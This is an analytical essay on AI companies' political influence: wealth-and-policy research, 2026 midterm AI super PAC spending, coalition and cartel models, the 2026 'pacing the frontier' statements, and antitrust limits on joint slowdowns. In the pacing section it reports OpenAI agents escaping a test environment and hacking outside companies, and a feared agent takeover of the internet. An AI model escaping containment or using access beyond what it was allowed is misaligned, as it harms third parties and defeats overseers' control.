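A few companies that dominate a market, even ones that share investors and lenders, form an oligarchy only if their owners' money also changes what governments do. Political scientists have tried to measure this influence for rich Americans in general, and the 2026 midterm elections were a test of it for the AI industry.

### What Gilens and Page measured

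The best-known study, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes and checked whether the American government made each change within four years. The surveys, conducted from 1981 to 2002, recorded each person's income, so Gilens and Page could estimate what share of people favoured each one at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, which stood in for the economic elite. They also scored how many powerful interest groups were for or against each change.

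With all the measures on a common scale, their main model gives these weights:

chance of adoption = constant + 0.03 × (middle-income support) + 0.76 × (elite support) + 0.56 × (interest-group support)

Gilens and Page found that middle-income support, on its own, predicts policy quite well, with a weight of 0.64. Once their model also includes the economic elite and interest groups, that weight becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero. When only a fifth of the elite favoured a change, the government made it about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when four-fifths did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and that they often get what they want only because richer people want it too.

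### How often the rich and the middle disagree

The support of middle-income and rich Americans has a correlation of 0.78 across the questions, so a statistical model has little information to separate their effects on policy. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the same questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent.

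That difference could easily be luck. The rich won about 98 of the 185 disputes, and coin flips would have given them 92 or 93 on average, give or take about 7. The count also treats a narrow disagreement, such as 51 per cent against 49, the same as a wide one, so it discards information that the original model used. According to the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, Page still thinks a small group of top earners is far more likely to see its preferences turned into policy.

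Omar Bashir made a similar count in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), and also used simulations to show that the original model tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even large gaps between the groups may matter little. Suppose three policies have the support of 70, 50 and 30 per cent of the rich, and 55, 35 and 15 per cent of the middle. The groups are 15 points apart on every policy but rank them in the same order, so a government that listened only to the rich would still start with the policy the middle likes best.

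Gilens replied that average citizens don't have influence if they get their way only when the rich happen to agree with them, since that stops when the rich change their minds. He is right, but this doesn't establish that average citizens have almost no influence, because the data can't show what would happen if the two groups disagreed more often.

The evidence of inequality that holds up mostly concerns the poor. Branham and colleagues found that the government adopted 38.5 per cent of the policies that only the rich supported and 37.5 per cent of those that only the middle class supported, but just 18.6 per cent of those that only the poor supported. The rich get the policies they want at least as often as the middle class, although there are far fewer of them, so each rich person probably has more influence.

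We can learn little about oligarchs from this evidence, because a household at the 90th percentile earned only about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. People with great fortunes are too rare to show up in ordinary surveys, and their opinions can be quite different from other people's. For a 2013 paper, Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people around Chicago, worth about $14 million on average. Only 35 per cent thought the government should spend whatever it takes to give every child a good state school, compared with 87 per cent of the public. Pollsters also rarely ask about the obscure tax provisions on which much wealth defence depends.

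More recent studies find that money matters but parties limit its effect. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. When their party's voters and the rich disagreed, senators usually sided with the party's voters.

*Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* reports that the wealthy's share of American political contributions has risen nearly fivefold, and that politicians who get more of this money vote more in line with wealthy people's interests. Donors also choose politicians who already agree with them, which makes it hard to show that the money changes votes, but the study argues that it does. Money can also influence who becomes a politician. Motolinia, Klašnja and Weschle (2025), in *The Super Rich and the Rest*, found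 that when campaigns are harder to finance, legislatures contain more wealthy members, and that the very wealthy gain most.

### How companies turn money into decisions

Campaign spending is the most visible way wealth influences policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

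Lobbying is cheaper than campaign spending and continues between elections. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Nvidia had spent only $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier, but even its 2025 spending was small compared with the $5.5 billion it expected to lose from a single export rule that year. Companies also offer politicians expertise. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to advise serious candidates of both parties on AI.

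Some people move from the industry into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan left the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz to work on AI policy in the White House. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at Sacks's firm are among the directors of the political group Innovation Council Action. People also move the other way. In 2025 Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. Such moves mean that officials may be making rules for former colleagues or future employers, but they aren't proof of capture, because governments need people who understand AI.

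Owning media gives a rich person some control over what voters hear. Elon Musk owns X, and Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*. In August 2025 a company run by David Ellison, whose father Larry founded Oracle, took over Paramount, which owns CBS News. But audiences can leave, and more than 200,000 people cancelled their *Post* subscriptions within days after Bezos stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate in October 2024.

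The last channel is the government's dependence on a company's services. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI to federal agencies for $1 for a year. An agency that has rebuilt its work around a product may find it hard to stop using it when the price goes up, and officials may hesitate to offend the supplier. Of the five channels, AI will probably change this one most. So far, though, there is little evidence of influence, and the government still ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026.

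### AI money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on election filings, lists donations to the network of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

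Public First, a rival network, wants binding safety rules for the leading developers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic prohibited spending its money on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. A third camp, which Gage calls AI populists, mostly attacks candidates it considers too close to the industry. It includes Guardrails Alliance, supported by tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic campaign staff.

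| Group | What it wants | Results in the general election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three of its competitive races but won in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

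These groups and their allies spent $72.3 million for or against candidates, by Gage's count from filings up to 6 November. The safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million of this, about 1.6 times the industry groups' $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

The filings understate the effort because they leave out overheads and most issue advertising by non-profits. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April they had raised more than $140 million, so the $27.9 million is about a fifth of their funds. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays Sledge's finding that the network moved over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog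 says breaks disclosure rules.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the industry did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. It spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's groups had failed while safety groups "won big". Koebler (2026) went further in *‘There Is One Fight’*, reading the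 election as a rejection of tech oligarchy.

Hashim is clearly right about the industry's groups, but the results are weaker evidence about safety groups than he suggests. The Democrats had one of their best elections in decades, and Public First's results mostly followed party lines. The populists' perfect record against 11 targets is less impressive than it looks, because it counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, once for each group that opposed him. The national swing could explain the defeats of the nine Republicans among the ten people targeted, but not that of the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

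The side that spent more did better overall, as expected if money influences elections, so the results don't show that money is powerless either. The two largest contests are evidence against that influence, since Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, and Graham had millions and still lost.

The industry also did much better in primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won theirs. White, in *Election results*, counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together and found that they got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But only 72 per cent of their spending went to the winning side, because they tended to spend more on the races they lost.

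Many of these candidates would have won anyway. Sledge found that just 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. A group that supports a sure winner probably hopes for a friendly hearing later, and election results can't show whether it gets one. It can also support both parties at once. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

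Money can also influence politicians before anyone spends it. Cryptocurrency companies spent heavily against their critics in 2024, and other candidates noticed. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, says he began donating to candidates open to regulation because he feared AI companies would silence politicians the same way. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid now. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

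AI groups spent little on candidates compared with what was at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion before the election, and the groups' total spending on candidates was less than 0.01 per cent of either company's value. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that if donations reliably bought policy, companies would donate far more. This is a good argument that the industry can't simply buy a Congress, but it applies less well to threats, which cost little if they work.

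### When owners pay for opposing sides

Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, describe the spending as a fight between industry factions. Anthropic and OpenAI's president financed opposite sides, so AI owners were not acting as a single ruling group on safety rules. A candidate attacked by one faction could hope for help from the other, as Bores did. The owners also don't fully control their staff. According to Curi, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

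The Campaign Legal Center argues that whichever of the two factions wins, a very small group dominates the debate and drowns out everyone else. Anthropic's $40 million was more than three times the $11.7 million that Guardrails Alliance, itself well funded by most standards, had raised by October. The rich factions may also decide which issues are debated. Leading the Future and Public First disagreed over safety rules and state powers, but not over whether private owners should control frontier AI or how much tax those owners should pay.

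This is an example of multipolar concentration in politics. The owners' rivalry is evidence against a united oligarchy, but Winters's theory doesn't require oligarchs to be united.

The public can still defeat both factions, or make one of them irrelevant, when enough people care. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. But direct votes are hard to use on technical questions. Few people have an opinion on how many hours a developer should be given to report an accident, and organised money has more influence on issues that few people follow.

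### State laws and the fight over their content

State laws are the best evidence that the AI industry can also lose on technical questions. In 2025 its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how a compromise between two senators collapsed. The Senate then removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. California later passed SB 53, which makes leading developers publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents. New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The industry was again divided over SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and several trade groups opposed.

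Critics reply that companies gain more by rewriting a law than by blocking it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that in 2023 AI companies were calling themselves "pro-regulation", a position that doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule. In 2024, after lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Meta, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53. SB 1047 would have required independent audits and a way to shut models down, neither of which is in SB 53.

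The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it. The final law drops the ban and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The companies it covers all have annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is less than 0.2 per cent of what they take in each year.

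Lobbying may not have caused all of these changes. Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, and she may also have had honest doubts about a new kind of law. Even the weakened laws impose duties that many companies had resisted, and legislators can strengthen them later. But the critics have identified a gap in the research on who influences policy. Gilens and Page recorded whether the government adopted a policy, so a study like theirs would probably count both state laws as victories for the public and leave out the provisions that companies had succeeded in removing.

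The same problem will arise in Congress. Hashim expects a federal law in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models and leaves states more freedom than earlier proposals did. Leading the Future also wants a federal law, but a light one that overrides state laws, so passage alone would not show which side had won. That will depend on whether the approval requirement survives the negotiations and how many state laws the federal law overrides.

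## When powerful rivals keep sharing power, and when one removes the others

On 12 September 2026, while AI companies and their executives were paying for opposing sides in the midterm elections, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business said publicly that AI should develop more slowly. Rivals can agree on one subject while they fight over another, but a small group of them can break up if some members join forces to remove the rest, or if an agreement collapses because each member would gain by breaking it. Political economists have studied how members remove each other mainly in dictatorships, while economists have studied broken agreements mainly in price cartels.

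### Why three rivals can be safer than two

*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruling group whose members can't make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power, such as soldiers or money. Any coalition with more than half of the total can remove everyone else and share the spoils. But the same rule then applies inside the coalition, so a member who helps remove a rival may be removed next. Members foresee this, so nobody joins a coalition that would later remove them.

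Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 12. Any two of them have more than half, so any two could remove the third. They hold back because of what would happen next:

| Coalition | Share of total power | What would happen next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 | 7 of 12 | The 4 removes the 3, with 4 of the remaining 7 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 of 12 | The 5 removes the 3, with 5 of the remaining 8 |
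| 4 and 5 | 9 of 12 | The 5 removes the 4, with 5 of the remaining 9 |

The weaker member of each pair refuses to join, so all three stay. The person with 3 is safe only because his two stronger rivals can't trust each other.

Now add a fourth person with a power of 10, which brings the total to 22. The three smaller members have 12 between them, and they already know that they can live together afterwards, so they remove the newcomer. He can't save himself by offering some of them an alliance. Even with the 4 and the 5 as partners he would have 10 of the coalition's 19, enough to remove them both, so they turn him down. If his power were 13 he would have 13 of 25 and could rule alone. (At exactly 12, neither he nor the other three would have more than half, and all four would stay.)

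A member whose power is growing is therefore in the most danger just before he becomes safe. This gives the others a reason to act against him early and gives him a reason to hide his growth. An AI company with a growing capability lead might be in this position, especially if its best models are unreleased.

Acemoglu and his colleagues also found that when the members are almost equally powerful, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on last. After a lasting group of *k*, the next lasting size is 2*k* + 1, the smallest at which *k* members have less than half of the power. Four nearly equal rivals would shrink to three, because three of them have a majority and can trust one another not to remove another member. The alliance of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus in ancient Rome fits the pattern. It began around 60 BC and held for several years, but Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC, and by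 49 BC the other two were at war. They had other reasons to fall out, including the death of Caesar's daughter, who was Pompey's wife.

The model leaves out three things that matter a lot in practice, one of which is binding promises. If the 4 and the 5 could sign a contract that a court would enforce, they could remove the 3 and share power safely. Companies, unlike members of a junta, can sign such contracts when the law allows the deal.

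The model also leaves out uncertainty, since everyone in it knows exactly how powerful everyone else is. In the mid-1920s Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin defeat Leon Trotsky. Stalin then allied with Nikolai Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had pushed Bukharin out too. None of these men would have helped him if they had known how powerful he would become.

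In the model, conflict also destroys nothing and its outcome is certain. If a fight would destroy half of what the winners hoped to share, they may prefer to put up with a rival they could beat. Groups that would shrink in the model can therefore stay together.

Small errors in measuring power can also change which coalition the model predicts. Suppose, unrealistically, that an AI developer's power were just its computing power. In the model, members prefer the least powerful coalition that can win and hold together, because each then gets a larger share of the spoils. On Epoch AI's best estimates for December 2025, that coalition would be Google, Meta and SpaceX, with 3.20 million of the five leading developers' 6.13 million chips. But if Google had 1.65 million chips instead of 1.58 million, which is well within Epoch AI's range, it would have more than half of the coalition's power and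 could remove its partners. The predicted coalition would then be Google, Anthropic and SpaceX.

This is not a sound way to forecast the AI industry, because companies can't vote each other out of a market, although they can buy a rival, refuse to rent it computers or persuade a government to exclude it. A government may not need a coalition. When the Russian state turned on its oligarchs, it was in the position of the 13, and their only hope would have been to unite before it reached that position.

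### How dictators escape their allies

Real rulers rarely start with more than half of the power. They depend on generals, ministers and party bosses who can remove them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders overthrew about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed far fewer. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), by the economist Roger Myerson, cites an earlier finding by Svolik that a leader's vulnerability to his inner circle may be the main influence on how long an autocratic regime lasts.

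Svolik explains how some dictators escape their allies' control. A new dictator can take a little more power whenever his allies aren't watching closely, for instance by appointing a friend to a command. The allies can punish him only with a coup. Plotters who fail usually go to prison or die, so the allies won't risk a coup over a small step they aren't sure he took. Each step he gets away with makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

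An invented example shows how little he may need to gain. If a successful coup is worth 10 to the plotters and a failed one costs them 30, they should act only when

10*p* > 30(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.75

where *p* is the chance of success. A dictator who lowers that chance from 80 to 70 per cent has stopped the coup, although it would still probably have worked. Svolik calls an autocracy "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten the leader and "established" once they can't. Most dictators fall before they get that far. By the late 1930s Stalin could have members of the Politburo, the party's highest committee, arrested and shot.

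Regular meetings and fixed terms help the allies because they make a breach easy to see. China limited its president to two terms in 1982, after Mao's long personal rule. When Xi Jinping had the limit abolished in 2018, everyone could see what he was doing, but nobody stopped him, because the rule had given the rest of the leadership no extra power to resist.

Myerson argues that a leader can benefit from being removable. People will fight for him only if they expect a reward afterwards, and they won't believe his promise of one if he can safely cheat them. He therefore wants his supporters to meet at a court or council, where they will hear if he cheats one of them and can abandon him together.

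Dictators often hire political loyalists for jobs that require competence because they fear losing power, according to *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026). A capable general wins battles but can also organise a palace coup, so a dictator who chooses a loyalist for his own safety gets a worse army. Leaders who are already secure tend to choose differently. AI systems that were both loyal and capable would remove the tradeoff between loyalty and competence.

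### How Venice kept its nobles in power for 500 years

Venice solved the same problem with a much larger group. In 1297 the republic made it easy for men who had recently sat in its Great Council to remain members and hard for anyone else to join. Over the next few decades, membership became hereditary. Historians call this the *Serrata*, or closing, although the council first grew to more than 1,000 members by admitting most of the leading families. These families ruled until Napoleon conquered the city in 1797.

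The nobles competed in trade and for office, and they went to great lengths to stop any family from getting ahead of the others. They used alternating lotteries and votes to choose the 41 men who elected the doge, the head of state, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. The doge served for life but wasn't allowed to open foreign governments' letters alone. After some nobles attempted a revolt in 1310, the council set up a committee, the Council of Ten, to look for plots. Its members served for one year, and no family could hold two seats at once. In 1355 Doge Marino Faliero conspired to make himself prince, and the Ten had him beheaded.

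These rules dealt with the weakness Svolik describes by letting the nobles catch a power grab while it was small. Closing the council also stopped an ambitious member from packing it with hundreds of supporters. Venice still let outsiders in when it needed money. It admitted 30 families after a war with Genoa in 1381, and in the seventeenth century it sold entry for 100,000 ducats.

The closing also protected profits. In *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), the economists Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler found that trade had made many newcomers rich, and that the most powerful merchants then used politics to keep the most profitable trade for themselves. So each noble had something valuable to lose if the system fell.

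Venice is encouraging evidence that rivals can share power for centuries, but AI development differs from it in two ways. One of five AI developers might come close to holding half of the total power, which no single Venetian noble out of a thousand could do. AI also changes faster than Venetian trade, which moved slowly enough for committees with annual terms to keep up.

### When competitors can keep an agreement

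Suppose no rival can remove the others, and all would be better off competing less. Economists usually study this with firms that sell the same product and set prices repeatedly. If *n* equal firms all charge the monopoly price, each earns Π/*n* per period, where Π is the monopoly profit. A firm that secretly charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost all of Π until the others find out. After that, competition drives everyone's profits to zero.

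Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. It measures the firms' patience, and it is smaller if the market might disappear before then. Keeping the agreement is worth

Π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/*n*) / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth Π once. The agreement holds if

(Π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms need a patience of at least 0.5 to keep an agreement, and five need at least 0.8. An agreement is harder to keep with more firms because each firm gives up a larger share of the market by keeping to it.

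Slow detection makes it harder too. A firm that can cheat for *k* periods before anyone notices collects Π each time, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With periods of one month:

| Number of firms | Patience needed if rivals notice after one month | Patience needed if they notice after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

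These conditions are easy to meet in a stable market, where an ordinary firm values next month's dollar at about 99 cents. AI is less stable, and a developer that sees a 5 per cent chance each month of losing its place to a new method would value next month's dollar at only about 94 cents (0.99 × 0.95). Four developers that needed six months to detect cheating could then no longer keep their agreement.

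Firms that meet the condition may still compete, because competing in every period is also a stable outcome. To collude, they have to settle on terms and believe that the others accept them. Shared investors could help, since an owner of two rivals may lose money when one cheats the other.

A more serious problem with applying the standard model to AI is that it assumes the honest firms can punish a cheat afterwards. A developer that breaks a joint slowdown might gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Suppose that cheating has a chance *q* of winning the whole market for good, and that a cheat who fails is left with nothing. If the market is worth V and *n* honest developers would share it equally, cheating is worth *q*V on average and honesty is worth V/*n*. Cheating is therefore worth more whenever *q* is greater than 1/*n*, however patient the developers are. With four developers, this means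 any chance of success above 25 per cent.

Fear of an accident raises this threshold. If racing ahead brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone, including the cheat, then cheating is worth only 0.8*q*V, and *q* has to exceed 31 per cent. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger will use the lower threshold, so an agreement among companies with different views about risk depends heavily on the least worried of them.

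### What the AI companies agreed on in 2026

The joint positions began on 28 July, when employees at several leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives, and asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

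OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to slow it, and that it hoped to help develop ways to do that. This committed the company to very little, since it didn't say how fast would be too fast.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the ones that had escaped at OpenAI could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

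1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers set aside years of feuds in nine hours. The executives supported a slower pace in general. A few days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting it into practice would be harder.

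On 29 September, less than three weeks after a call to slow down, the companies instead signed a promise to check their work more carefully. President Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards in a voluntary accord, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the participants as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

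This is roughly what cartel theory predicts. An audit costs a developer some money and takes perhaps a few days, and rivals that skip it gain little. A developer that slows down could lose the lead. The president had also rejected the calls for regulation, so he would not have signed anything that required a slowdown.

In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing of the most advanced models. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause because he thought it infeasible and didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario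 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Whether only joint action can slow the race

The case for acting together is that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down while the others race loses its customers and its best researchers, but it can win the market by racing while they slow down. So each one races whatever it expects the others to do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone went slower. In their July statement, the employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

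Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

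OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's evaluators show that one company can be careful on its own, at least when that means a delay of a few weeks or some loss of privacy. They are weak evidence that a company would give up its lead on its own. The prisoner's dilemma describes that choice better, although it leaves out the company's own fear of an accident, which could make slowing down attractive even if nobody else did.

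The cartel condition helps explain why Amodei put the evaluators first. He calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. If evaluators noticed a secret training run within a month instead of six, the patience that four developers need would fall from 0.95 to 0.75. They might also catch the cheating developer before its lead became permanent. But the companies could use the same monitoring to enforce an agreement that served only their profits, so it matters whether the evaluators report to the public or to the other companies.

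An agreement among Americans wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If the American leaders were six months ahead and halved their pace while everyone else continued at full speed, their competitors would gain half a month every month and catch up in a year. In practice it would probably take longer, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders and would have less to copy. Amodei would also keep export controls on chips to slow China down. A joint American slowdown could therefore gain some time without China's agreement, but an indefinite one would need it.

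If it worked, a joint limit would stop any one AI developer from becoming strong enough to do without the others, as the Council of Ten did with Venetian nobles. Critics of the proposals worry that it would also help the existing developers keep power among themselves.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes companies bending regulation so that it protects them from competition instead of protecting the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about Amodei's earlier proposals, compares them to a drug company designing the approval process for cheap generic drugs and making it so costly that none reach the market. According to the piece, concern for safety gives AI companies the means to do the same, and restrictions on open-source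 models are central to those proposals.

The charge has some force for open-weight models, because they limit the prices the leading companies can set. A law that kept the most capable of these models off the market would remove that limit, whatever its purpose. Testing and audits also cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they burden the small one more unless the law exempts it.

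Amodei's plan would also let states set stricter rules than the federal law in most areas, and companies that obey the federal law would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for a single national rule and immunity for companies that followed it.

The effect of the waiting period depends on which developers it covers. If every developer must wait 90 days, a company that is three months ahead stays three months ahead, and the law may help preserve the current order. If it covers only the leader, rivals could use those 90 days to catch up. Whether the plan protects Anthropic therefore depends more on its details than on Amodei's motives.

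Sincere concern and commercial advantage can also go together. In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Each had been advertising mainly to keep up with the others. Congress instead imposed a ban, which took effect in January 1971. The ban had a good public-health reason, but it also benefited established companies by saving them a great deal of money and making it harder for new brands to become known.

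### What competition law allows rivals to agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise to develop AI more slowly is hard to classify because it might count as a safety standard or as an agreement to sell a worse product than competition would produce.

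On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they argue the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to each company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

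Their evidence of an agreement seems weak so far. Four executives endorsed a general idea in public on the same day, but competitors may lawfully read one another's essays and reach the same conclusion. A private promise to delay particular models would be much stronger evidence.

| What the companies do | Likely treatment under American law |
| --- | --- |
| Each slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
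| They jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, because the law protects lobbying |
| They share research on safety or warn each other of security flaws | Usually lawful, under the rule of reason |
| They write a common safety test, and each decides how to use it | Usually lawful, but riskier if they use it to exclude a rival |
| They agree to delay models or limit training | Risky, and perhaps illegal per se |
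| They agree on prices | Illegal, and possibly a crime |

Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they blamed their race for making AI unsafe.

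Regulators have also acted against rivals who held back a technology together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies delayed something that would have made their products safer, while AI developers would be delaying a product they consider dangerous. The moral difference is large, but a court that looks only at competition might give it little weight.

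Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay, calling some forms of coordination "legally challenging". He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for a waiver before beginning. Felstead had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. The threat of a lawsuit can also deter companies from making an agreement that a court would have allowed.

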